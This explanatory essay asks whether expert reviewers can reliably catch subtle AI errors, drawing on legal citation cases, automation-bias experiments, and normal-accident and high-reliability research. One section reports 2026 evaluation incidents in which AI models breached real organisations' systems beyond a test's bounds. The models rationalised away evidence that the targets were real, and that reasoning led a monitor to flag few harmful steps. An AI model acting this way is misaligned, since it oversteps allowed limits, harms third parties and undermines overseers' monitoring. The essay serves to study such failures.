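# Can Expert Teams with Strong Incentives Reliably Catch Subtle AI Errors?

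## What counts as catching a subtle AI error

Many lawyers, programmers and doctors now let an AI tool write the first draft of a brief, a program or a patient's record. The tools are mostly large language models, which produce text by predicting what is likely to come next, and they make mistakes. Organisations that use them usually rely on a skilled person to correct the draft and take responsibility for it, often someone who could lose a licence or a job. Whether people in that position can keep catching errors year after year depends partly on how obvious the errors are. A subtle error looks like correct work, and people can detect it only by checking it against a source, a calculation or the world.

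### Obvious and subtle errors

Law has the best-known examples, because judges put them on the record. In 2023, two New York lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, relied on at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions on such errors, that the lawyers at first stood by the cases and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. An invented case such as *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* looks much like a real one, but a single database search exposes it, so this kind of error is at the obvious end of the range.

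A harder kind of error appeared in *United States v. Farris* (2026), a decision of the Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court. A lawyer with 40 years' experience had filed two briefs that began as drafts from CoCounsel, a legal AI tool. The authorities that troubled the judges were all real, but three quotations did not appear in the cited sources, and the briefs misdescribed two of the court's earlier decisions. In one of those, *Washington*, the court had upheld an increase in a defendant's sentence, but the brief described the decision as a reversal. Looking up *Washington* would have confirmed that it was a real case on the right topic, but only reading it would have revealed the mistake. The lawyer missed it although he spent six hours working on the draft. The judges' first clue was the file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results". Large firms, including Sullivan & Cromwell, have also filed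 AI errors.

A false citation refers to a source that does not exist or does not say what the writer claims. People often call it a hallucination when an AI produced it. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) sorted the errors in real filings into five kinds: a case that does not exist, a case name attached to another case's reference number, a wrong page, an altered quotation, and a real case that does not support the claim. They then planted errors of each kind in legal briefs and had AI models look for them. Their best system, built on GPT-5, reliably found cases that did not exist, but it found 83.2% of the misrepresented cases and only 52.8% of the wrong page references.

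Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, found an even steeper drop. The AI models tested caught 93 to 100% of citations when Verma had swapped in an unrelated case, but 37 to 61% when Verma had changed only the page number in a court opinion, because they tended to accept any page on the right topic. These results are for software from mid-2026 or earlier, and a lawyer might do better or worse. For both, though, looking up a citation takes seconds, while deciding whether a judge's reasoning supports a sentence takes longer because it requires reading the reasoning.

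Checking that a cited source exists and contains the stated claim is sometimes not enough. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of an answer that cites a federal rule for a 30-day deadline to appeal. The rule exists and does contain that deadline. But in a civil case the parties get 60 days if one of them is the federal government, so the answer is right for many clients but not all.

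Court records probably understate errors of this sort. Charlotin had counted 1,455 cases by 17 May 2026. Social Science Space analyzed incidents up to December 2025 and ranked fabricated citations as the most common type, but that ranking covers only errors somebody caught, and fabricated citations are the easiest to catch.

In software, an obvious error stops the program from running or makes it fail its tests. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call silent failures, where AI-written code passes the tests but contains a security hole. They confirmed 170 in 1,030 runs, though the systems all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated model, so this rate is no guide to current tools. One task was to repair a program that built operating-system commands from outside text, which lets an attacker insert their own commands. The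 AI's patch added a check on the text's length and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous step in place. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs. A reviewer skimming the change would see tidy code with a new safety check. *AIRA* (2026), a framework for auditing AI-written code, describes a related pattern in which the program discards an error and continues as if nothing had happened.

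The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) has medical examples of both kinds. The province's purchasing agency had tested "AI scribes", which listen to a consultation and write the medical note, on two simulated visits. Of the 20 products it approved, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, which is a fairly obvious error, at least to the doctor who has just chosen the drug. Other notes contained the routine phrase "no masses found" although nobody in the recording had discussed masses. A colleague who was not in the room has no reason to doubt it. Seventeen of the 20 products also left out details of a patient's mental health problems in at least one of the tests.

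Missing material may be the hardest error to catch, because there is no wrong sentence to notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through a range of AI reviewers. The best one caught 71. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had created by deleting something from a paper.

### Detection rate and residual errors

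The 71 out of 100 is a detection rate, the share of the errors present that reviewers catch. Litvak could calculate it only because the errors were planted. In ordinary work nobody knows how many errors the documents contained, so a firm that found none last year may have had none or may have missed them.

The detection rate also depends on which errors one counts. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings were deliberately wrong. The experts caught 29% of the wrong ratings that were off by two points, 55% of those off by four, and 44% overall. They also objected to 10% of the correct ratings, which matters because a reviewer who objects to everything has a perfect detection rate. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), almost every AI reviewer also did better on blatant errors in scientific papers than on subtle ones.

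Residual errors are the ones that remain after all review. Their number is the number of documents, times the share that contain an error, times the share of errors that reviewers miss. If an organisation produces 10,000 documents a year with a tool that puts an error in 2% of them, there are 200 errors, and reviewers who catch 90% miss 20. If the tool improves and errs in only 0.5% of documents, but the reviewers relax or tire and catch only 60% of the errors, they still miss 20 out of 50.

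| | Errors present | Caught | Residual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 documents, 2% wrong, 90% detection | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| 10,000 documents, 0.5% wrong, 60% detection | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 30,000 documents, 0.5% wrong, 60% detection | 150 | 90 | 60 |

The tool is four times better, but just as many errors reach the client. The last row allows for growth in the number of drafts, since people produce more when drafts are easier to produce. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency. If AI triples the applications it receives while better screening halves its error rate, harmful approvals rise by half.

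People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found this in a field experiment with people who label data. In one of its studies, they missed more than half of the targets when only one item in ten was a target.

There is also an argument that detection would fall even among reviewers who behave sensibly. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a reviewer who weighs the minutes spent checking against the cost of a missed error. The longer the reviewer looks, the smaller the chance that an error is still there, and at some point another minute is no longer worth it. In the model that point comes when the chance of a remaining error has dropped to

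*q*† = κ / (*c* − *R*)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error, *c* the cost of missing one and *R* the cost of repairing one, all in minutes. If finding an error takes 5 minutes, repairing it 10 and missing it costs 600, the reviewer stops at about 0.85%. The quality of the tool does not appear in the formula. A better tool means less checking, and the same share of errors gets through.

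The numbers in the table fit this model exactly, with a stopping point of 0.2%. So the reviewers in the second row are not necessarily lazy. The organisation has used the tool's improvement to save time. Residual errors start to fall only once the tool's error rate drops below the stopping point, and then a sensible reviewer does not check at all. If the reviewers in the second row believed the tool was ten times better than it is, they would stop checking, and all 50 errors would get through.

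The exact tie depends on Lijo's assumption about how quickly people find errors; under other assumptions, the residual rate changes. Lijo has tested the idea only on an AI reviewer checking figures in business briefs. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafting tool's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate.

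"Reliably" can therefore mean different things. If it means a high detection rate, the reviewers in the first row are reliable and those in the second are not, but the two groups are equally reliable if it means few residual errors. A hospital may care mainly that no catastrophic error gets through, and neither number measures that, because 20 residual errors could be twenty misspelt names or nineteen misspelt names and a fatal dose.

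Time matters most for catastrophic errors. If one residual error in a thousand is catastrophic and there are 20 residual errors a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 2% in the first year and about 18% over ten years, even if everyone's performance stays the same. It is also hard to prove that few residual errors exist. By the standard formula that Lijo uses, an organisation has to audit about 1,500 documents and find no errors to be 95% sure that no more than 0.2% of its documents are wrong.

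### Automation bias

Reviewers miss some errors because errors are rare and time is limited. Another cause is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, studied it with NASA funding in the 1990s. *Automation*, the final report on that work, distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a lawyer doesn't check a citation because the checking software raised no alert. A commission error is following the aid's wrong advice although better information was available, as when a lawyer files the software's account of a case without opening the case.

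In the first experiment in the report, Skitka had 80 students do a simple flight simulation. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Skitka told the students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

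Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on the same screen, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. They did not trust the aid blindly, since on average they guessed that it was right about 81% of the time, which was lower than its actual accuracy. The students who made the most errors tended to agree that the aid let them off-load responsibility.

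The students with the aid still scored higher overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. The aid was right on 88 events, and its help there outweighed the harm on the other 12. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), the journal version, stressed that people without the aid did better, which is true of the events the aid failed to announce. An organisation that tracked only total errors would have kept the aid, with good reason, but would not have noticed that its people failed to catch slightly more than half of the aid's errors.

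The participants were students in a simulator in the 1990s, working for course credit. They had no expertise and nothing at stake, and they had to react within seconds, while a lawyer reviewing a brief can stop and look things up. Skitka also ran the task with two-person crews, but those were students as well. We don't know how much of the effect would remain in a team of professionals with their careers at stake. People who study accidents have approached similar questions in three ways. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some complex systems have serious failures built into their structure, which careful staff cannot remove. Researchers who spent time on aircraft carriers and in air traffic control replied that some well-run organisations do hazardous work for decades with very few serious errors. Others would rather change the task so that it depends less on vigilance.

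## The case that careful organisations still have accidents

Organisations know that parts break and people make mistakes, so they add alarms, backups and inspections. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the Yale sociologist Perrow argued that in some systems, two or more small failures will eventually combine in a way no designer foresaw and get past all of these safeguards. He called the result a normal accident, or system accident.

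Charles Perrow calls an accident "normal" when it comes from the structure of the system, though such accidents may be very rare. *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), a blog post of extracts from his book, includes his explanation: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." Far more often, a single component such as a valve or a procedure fails, and the damage follows in a way anyone can understand. Perrow thought organisations could prevent these simpler accidents. His theory is therefore about occasional catastrophes, and it does little to explain the ordinary errors that remain in a year's documents.

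### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

According to Perrow, normal accidents become inevitable only in systems with two properties. One is interactive complexity, meaning that a system's parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can easily see. Perrow's example is the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, an oil tanker that scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, and leaked past a shaft seal into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The cargo reached the engine because the two were close together, not because a designer had connected them. The crew then sprayed the fire with water, which spread the oil.

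The opposite of a complex interaction is a linear one, where trouble follows the planned sequence. If one station on an assembly line stops, everybody can see what will happen at the next. Perrow stressed that even the most complex systems consist mainly of linear interactions, so complex and linear systems differ in degree.

The other property is tight coupling, where one step follows another with little slack for noticing and recovering from a problem. Operators cannot pause a chemical reaction while they look up what to do. The steps have to happen in a fixed order, and the only backups are the ones designers planned in advance. People can improvise in a loosely coupled system such as a university, where they can find a substitute for an absent teacher or put off a decision until next term.

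Combining the two properties gives a grid, shown here with some of Perrow's own examples.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

Normal accidents happen in systems where parts interact in unexpected ways and there is little time to recover. A dam can fail disastrously, but the cause is a broken component, which engineers can understand. Surprises are common in a university, but it usually has time to recover from them.

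Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are also hard to manage. In the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow explains that tight coupling calls for central control, because events move fast and only people at the top can see the whole system. Complexity calls for decentralised control, because only the operators near the equipment can make sense of several small, odd failures. Perrow doubted that an organisation could be both centralised and decentralised, and found that most risky ones leaned towards central control. Trying harder would not solve this. Perrow wanted society to abandon the most dangerous systems, shrink them, or redesign them to be more linear and more loosely coupled. Air traffic control had already moved in that direction, with rules that kept aircraft further apart and in separate lanes.

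### Three Mile Island

The theory grew out of the accident on 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. At about 4 a.m., the pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. That water carried heat away from the reactor's own cooling system. Backup pumps started automatically, but no water got through because valves on the backup lines were closed, probably since a test two days earlier.

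Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and the reactor's cooling water began to escape. The valve's light on the control panel went out, which meant only that the electrical command to close had been sent, but the operators concluded that the valve had closed.

Perrow counted four failures here: the pumps, the closed valves, the stuck relief valve and the light. Three had happened before, and the operators could easily have dealt with any one of them alone. Together they produced accurate but misleading readings. Steam bubbles in the system pushed up the water level in the one vessel where operators could read it, so the reactor seemed to have too much water when it was running short. The operators cut back the emergency water, as they had been trained to do when the reading was high.

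About two hours into the accident, someone who had just arrived worked out what was wrong, and the operators shut a second valve behind the stuck one. More than half of the core melted. Perrow thought that without the newcomer the whole core could have melted and broken through the containment. The operators were skilled and had every reason to be careful, since they were standing next to the reactor, but they didn't understand what was happening inside it.

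### Near misses with nuclear weapons

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the theory on an organisation that seemed to refute it. The US military had kept thousands of nuclear weapons on alert for decades without an accidental nuclear explosion. Sagan found a long series of near misses in the records.

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. The guard shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, and it sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed that war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing the car's lights. A few days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile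 on its way from Cuba to Florida. They had been running a test tape of a simulated attack just as a satellite came over the horizon.

Safety equipment played a part in both cases, and Sagan later argued that adding more safeguards can do more harm than good. Perrow had explained accidents mainly by structure, and in *The Limits of Safety* Sagan added conflicting goals within organisations. In *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, the blogger Milan reproduces the book's closing passage, which describes the military's orders as impossible to fulfil. Commanders had to be able to launch an attack at any moment, under any circumstances, and never have a serious accident, but each goal interfered with the other. In Perrow's summary of the findings, production pressures, group interests and "macho" values took priority over safety.

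The same interests got in the way of learning. The people who report a near miss are often those whose careers the report could damage, and in the military, secrecy kept many reports from people who could have used them. Some lessons never spread, and others were wrong. This matters for any organisation that relies on people with much to lose, because a lawyer who fears a penalty for errors has a reason to check a draft carefully, but also a reason not to report an error that got through. Sagan thought the military did better than anyone should have expected, and that the near misses showed the limits of what organisations can do rather than military incompetence.

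### Normalised deviance

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the rocket boosters, where rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold. Engineers at the company that made the boosters had argued against the launch the night before.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch Challenger and found no deliberate wrongdoing. Engineers had seen damaged O-rings on earlier flights and recorded them openly, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which a departure from a safety standard becomes the new standard because nothing bad has happened yet. By January 1986 the burden of proof had reversed, and those with doubts about a launch had to show that it was unsafe.

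Perrow did not consider *Challenger* a normal accident, since people had made large, avoidable mistakes. Vaughan's account is similarly gloomy, because the people who made those mistakes were competent and were following procedure. The two explanations can overlap. At Three Mile Island, the temperature near the relief valve was high during the accident, which should have suggested that the valve was open. But a small leak had caused high readings there for weeks, and the operators had got used to them.

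*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies Vaughan's idea to AI companies. It identifies four mechanisms from past disasters: pressure to produce makes safety work look like an obstacle, a run of successes gives false assurance, divided organisations keep information from people who could act on it, and regulators grow too close to the firms they oversee. The last of these happened before the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, when Boeing employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the aviation regulator. Barkett and colleagues see all four at AI companies, which test their own models against standards they largely set themselves.

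All three of their historical cases ended in disaster, so, as they acknowledge, the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. Their evidence leaves out organisations that drifted for years without an accident, or that noticed and corrected themselves. The mechanism still applies directly to reviewing AI output. A reviewer who skips a check and hears no complaint learns to see the check as unnecessary, even if the document was wrong and nobody noticed.

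### The 2026 test incidents

These problems appeared in AI companies' own work in 2026. Before releasing a model, the companies test how well it can hack by having it break into a fictional company's computers in an exercise and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a security firm, built some of these exercises for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. In a small number of runs, models from all four reached the open internet and entered the systems of real organisations.

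Anthropic gave its first account on 30 July. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. No one had checked every route to the internet before the tests began. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had different expectations of how the tests would run.

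Irregular also assumed that no real company shared its name with the fictional company in one exercise. Its staff had run a background check on the name but missed a little-known website that used it. Some models mistook the real company for their target, either because they could not reach the simulated one or because they searched more widely. Irregular typically had 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests.

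The logs recorded the incidents, but these were hard to spot because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of the advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. Ordinary monitoring software looks for signs of an attack, and these logs were full of them because the exercise was to attack. Anthropic had begun tightening security across the company in April, but it concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. The company had been relying mainly on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

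Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI disclosed a separate incident on 21 July, in which OpenAI's models had broken out of a sealed test. The search began two days after the disclosure and within a day found three incidents among 141,006 runs. Two of the three affected organisations had noticed nothing, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. In early August, Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported that Meta had confirmed an incident too. Google confirmed three incidents from May only on 18 September, although Irregular said it had notified all the relevant companies in late July.

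Even a search for exactly this problem was incomplete. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, that the July search had missed. Staff came across the overlooked records while preparing files for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. A much wider search, of about 481 million records, found no others as serious.

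In July, Anthropic thought the models had mostly mistaken the real systems for part of a simulation, because that is what they wrote in their reasoning. By September, it had concluded that the models had been explaining away good evidence that the systems were real, and that it should not have relied so heavily on that reasoning. The reasoning would also have misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, because it gave plausible explanations for harmful steps. When Anthropic ran the monitor on the most serious incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions with the reasoning included and about half with it removed.

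### Normal accident or ordinary mistake?

There is some support for calling this a normal accident in Perrow's sense, in which small failures interact. The open connection would have done less harm if nobody real had shared the fictional company's name, and the shared name would have been harmless in a sealed test. The instruction that there was no internet was meant to define the exercise, but it misled the models by giving them reason to treat real computers as simulated.

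But the system was not tightly coupled. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so there was plenty of time to stop one, but nobody was watching closely enough. Months went by before anybody looked. The missing precautions were also fairly obvious. Anthropic's own list included checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time. By Perrow's own definitions, this was mainly a preventable component failure.

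It was also a common-mode failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* quotes an Irregular spokesperson calling the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Irregular later said that Google's incidents had the same cause. These companies have separate safety teams, but that did not help when they all depended on one supplier's setup.

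Sagan and Vaughan explain more of what happened than Perrow does. The tests had to be realistic, fast and contained, and those aims conflicted. Anthropic also described an earlier choice between two versions of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident. One version had extra training in respecting boundaries. The other scored slightly worse on safety tests, but employees found it much more usable. The decline looked acceptable because it was no larger than earlier fluctuations, and Anthropic released the more usable version. It now calls dropping the extra training a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

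Sagan's theory, however, would predict more concealment than there was. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look, and Anthropic published its findings and a correction. The theory better fits Google's later confirmation and Irregular's refusal in August to say whether other clients were affected.

### Objections to the theory

Critics complain that normal accident theory is hard to prove wrong. If a nuclear plant has an accident, that fits the theory, and if the plant runs safely for forty years, that fits too, because the theory predicts that accidents will be rare. Perrow answers partly that most accidents are not the kind his theory covers. He attributed *Challenger*, Chernobyl, the Bhopal chemical disaster and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill to large, avoidable mistakes. This makes the theory more precise, but it leaves some of the worst disasters of its time unexplained.

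He also argued that catastrophes are rarer than dangerous failures because they require other conditions to coincide, such as the wind direction and a crowd of people nearby. After Bhopal, where a gas leak killed thousands, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential, but in those cases the other conditions had not coincided. Sagan responded to the problem by studying near misses, which are more numerous than accidents, and comparing what each theory would predict about them. That is a better test, though someone still has to decide whether a near miss shows that the safeguards failed or worked.

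Complexity and coupling are also hard to measure. Perrow placed industries on the grid by judgement, and the safety engineer Nancy Leveson and others have criticised his classification. Without a scale, people can end up calling a system complex just because it has had a strange accident. Perrow accepted that these were matters of degree, but he listed features for comparing systems, such as whether a process can wait, whether its steps can change order, and whether a substitute is available. Those features are enough to distinguish a reactor from a university, but probably not one hospital from another.

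The most damaging objection concerns the founding example, Three Mile Island. In September 1977 a relief valve of the same kind had stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency water. An engineer at the company that built both reactors warned colleagues about it, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001) that management failures, especially in passing on information, explain the accident well enough. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that before Three Mile Island, Bhopal and other disasters, people knew of the risks but social, political and economic factors kept them from acting.

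Perrow agreed that the plant's owners had not tried very hard, but argued that an accident would have come eventually even if they had. He also distrusted explanations put together after an accident, because investigators blame the conditions they find at the site without looking at the plants that had the same conditions and no accident. Government inspectors declared a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before a gas leak there, and afterwards called it an accident waiting to happen. Sagan's work suggests a different reply, that organisations with conflicting interests will often fail to pass on warnings, however obvious those warnings seem later.

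Hopkins has the better argument about Three Mile Island, because the crucial combination had already happened once and someone had understood it. Sagan's reply has force, but it changes the theory. If accidents happen because organisations ignore warnings, then some organisations may ignore fewer than others, and it is worth asking how they do it. Perrow's stronger claim, that some accidents would happen even in an organisation that acted on every warning, may be true, but Three Mile Island does not establish it.

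### Which AI-assisted work is tightly coupled

Most work that people now check for AI errors is closer to a university than to a reactor. A legal brief due in a week is loosely coupled, because the lawyer can check the citations in any order, ask a colleague to take over, or start again. The same brief is more tightly coupled an hour before the deadline. A wrong citation is a component failure, and Perrow's theory doesn't imply that such errors are inevitable. Having time is not enough to prevent them, though. The lawyer in *Farris* spent six hours on a draft and still missed the errors.

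The time available to correct an error in a medical note can depend on the setting. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary on a US government patient-safety site, says that many healthcare organisations are complex enough to meet Perrow's definition but that only hospitals are tightly coupled. If an AI scribe records the wrong drug at a family doctor's routine appointment, the doctor may have until the end of the day to correct the note. On a hospital ward, a nurse may give the drug within the hour, and other staff may base decisions on the record.

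When a software change waits two weeks for a scheduled release, people have time to reconsider it. They have much less time when an AI agent changes a live system, especially if other programs react to the change within seconds. Automated trading is similar, and Perrow named global financial markets as a possible recent addition to the dangerous corner of the grid. In these jobs a reviewer may spot an error too late to stop its effects, so a high detection rate gives less protection than it would in a law office.

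Organisations can also tighten the coupling themselves. A firm that receives drafts in minutes may promise clients a faster turnaround or let the tool send routine documents without waiting for approval. Each step saves time but removes some of the slack reviewers need to catch an error before it does damage.

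## The case that some organisations keep errors rare for decades

The flight deck of an aircraft carrier has very little slack. Jets land on a short, moving runway, close to fuel and live bombs, while others prepare to take off, and many of the deck crew are about 20. Normal accident theory gives little reason to expect such a place to be safe, yet US carriers in the 1980s seemed to have very few serious accidents.

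Three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to know why some organisations can do hazardous work for long periods with very few serious failures. They were Todd La Porte, a political scientist who had flown for the Marine Corps; Karlene Roberts, a psychologist; and Gene Rochlin, a physicist. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, they began in 1984, and La Porte got the team aboard two aircraft carriers. They also studied air traffic control and Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility, including its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. They called these high-reliability organisations.

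*The beginnings of HRO research* explains that Roberts used the name "high-reliability organisation" for organisations that could repeatedly have failed with catastrophic results but did not. Things could still go wrong in them, and their reliability was measured in relative terms, such as the number of collisions for a given number of aircraft movements.

### Landing an aircraft

A jet landing on a carrier lowers a hook, which catches a steel cable stretched across the deck. Engines below deck control how strongly the cables resist, and the crew must set them for the weight of each aircraft. If the setting is too heavy, the cable can tear out the hook, and if it is too light, the aircraft can roll off the end of the deck into the sea.

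*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how the crew checks these settings. A different team sets each of the four engines by hand, in separate compartments. The control tower and the officer guiding the pilot's landing each repeat the settings aloud, and as many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening. Experienced listeners know how a normal landing sounds and react almost at once to anything that doesn't fit, even though they don't follow every word. Many of them also know each other's jobs, so someone in another part of the ship can recognise a wrong setting.

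In April 1987 the carrier *Enterprise* made its 250,000th such landing, with no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting. Veterans guessed that there had been six or seven serious setting errors across the whole US fleet in twenty years, and Rochlin and colleagues put the rate at about one in a million settings. That rate covers only the errors that were not corrected in time. Nobody knows what share of errors crews caught, because they did not have to report a wrong setting if they corrected it in time.

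Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck may stop flight operations without asking a superior, and has a duty to do so if they see a danger. Officers may criticise the decision afterwards, but they do not punish a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulate one who was right. Planning is also less hierarchical than one might expect. The units argue about the next day's flights, each resisting demands that would endanger its own people, and a senior officer steps in only if they cannot agree.

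Perrow had doubted that an organisation could be centralised and decentralised at once. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) summarise the reply from high-reliability research that these organisations centralise their goals and culture but decentralise their decisions. A captain can leave a decision to a 20-year-old on deck because both have learned the same rules and priorities. In *Collective Mind in Organizations*, Weick and Roberts (1993) added that people on the flight deck do their own jobs with the whole operation in mind and adjust to what others are doing. A dozen listeners would be much less useful if each attended only to their own task.

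### Training a crew that keeps changing

About half of a carrier's officers leave every year, and almost the entire crew changes within about forty months. Schools on shore teach only the basics. Sailors learn the rest on the ship, especially during the "workup", the long training period before each deployment. They practise for weeks with individual aircraft, then for many more weeks with increasing numbers. All but the most junior people teach while they learn. The chief petty officers hold much of the ship's knowledge. They are senior specialists who have often spent years in the same trade on similar ships.

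Rochlin and colleagues came to think that turnover made the carriers safer. New officers question the established methods and long-serving chiefs defend them, so the crew keeps re-examining its procedures instead of getting comfortable with them. But they acknowledge that a ship can also lose a useful innovation when the person who thought of it leaves.

The researchers' evidence for training is better. The Navy shortened one ship's workup by two weeks to save money, and the crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise. They managed it, but the researchers saw higher risks. On a brand-new carrier, the first crew could not arrange the aircraft on deck effectively. Inexperience was part of the reason, but the designers had also placed a model of the deck where it blocked the responsible officer's view of the real one.

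### Did the researchers simply pick winners?

Studying only successful organisations makes it hard to learn why they succeed. If aircraft carrier crews and air traffic controllers both train constantly, the training may explain their safety, but organisations that had disasters may have trained just as much. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts reviews more than thirty years of this research and concedes that in most of it, researchers still choose cases by their results.

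The sociologist Mathilde Bourrier, who has studied nuclear plants herself, defends the Berkeley group's choice of organisations in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* (2011). She explains that the group never meant to draw a representative sample. They had noticed some organisations doing far better than expected and wanted to describe how these worked from day to day, and they did not offer recommendations. This is a fair defence of the field studies, since one long run of safe operation is enough to raise doubts about a theory that says accidents are bound to happen. It doesn't help anyone who wants to turn the findings into recommendations. Both Bourrier and Roberts regret that "high reliability" has become a marketing label.

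Perrow also accused the researchers of getting too close to the people they studied. The accusation has some basis, since in their 1987 paper they thank the Navy as a "gracious host" and call the carriers' performance "astonishing". But the Berkeley group watched people work on ordinary days, while Perrow and Sagan relied on documents, many written after something had gone wrong.

Roberts raises another limit, that the group studied only parts of organisations. An organisation can be highly reliable at one task but not at another. Flight operations on the *Enterprise* had an excellent record, but the same ship ran aground on a rock off San Diego in the 1980s, perhaps partly because of an unusually demanding exercise.

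It is also unclear how much the crews' habits reduced losses. Flight Safety Australia cites US Navy figures of 776 aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. These totals cover all naval aircraft and are not adjusted for how much they flew. Over the same decades the Navy introduced the angled flight deck, lights to guide pilots in, and radar control of approaches, so better equipment probably explains part of the improvement.

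Nancy Leveson, one of the critics of Perrow's grid, also doubts that these cases contradict his theory. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues point out that air traffic control is loosely coupled by design because aircraft are spaced apart, as Perrow had also noted. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay or divert a plane. If they are right, the field studies don't show that good habits can overcome tight coupling, and the "high-reliability" label partly reflects good design. But the objection makes the cases more relevant to AI review, because most of that work is loosely coupled too.

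The studies establish that people can do dangerous work for a long time with very few serious errors. They are much weaker evidence about which of the many things those people did kept errors rare.

### Five habits, and what they would ask of a review team

Karl Weick, an organisational theorist who had joined the Berkeley group early on, condensed the research into five habits with Sutcliffe and Obstfeld in *Organizing for High Reliability* (1999). *Managing the Unexpected* (Weick and Sutcliffe, 2007) illustrates the habits with a planned burn that escaped. In May 2000 a crew set out to burn 300 acres of a national monument in New Mexico to prevent a larger wildfire, but the fire spread over 48,000 acres and destroyed 235 homes in and around Los Alamos. The example explains the habits well but does little to prove that they work, because anyone who investigates a disaster can find lapses,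 and plenty of other planned burns may have had the same lapses and ended safely.

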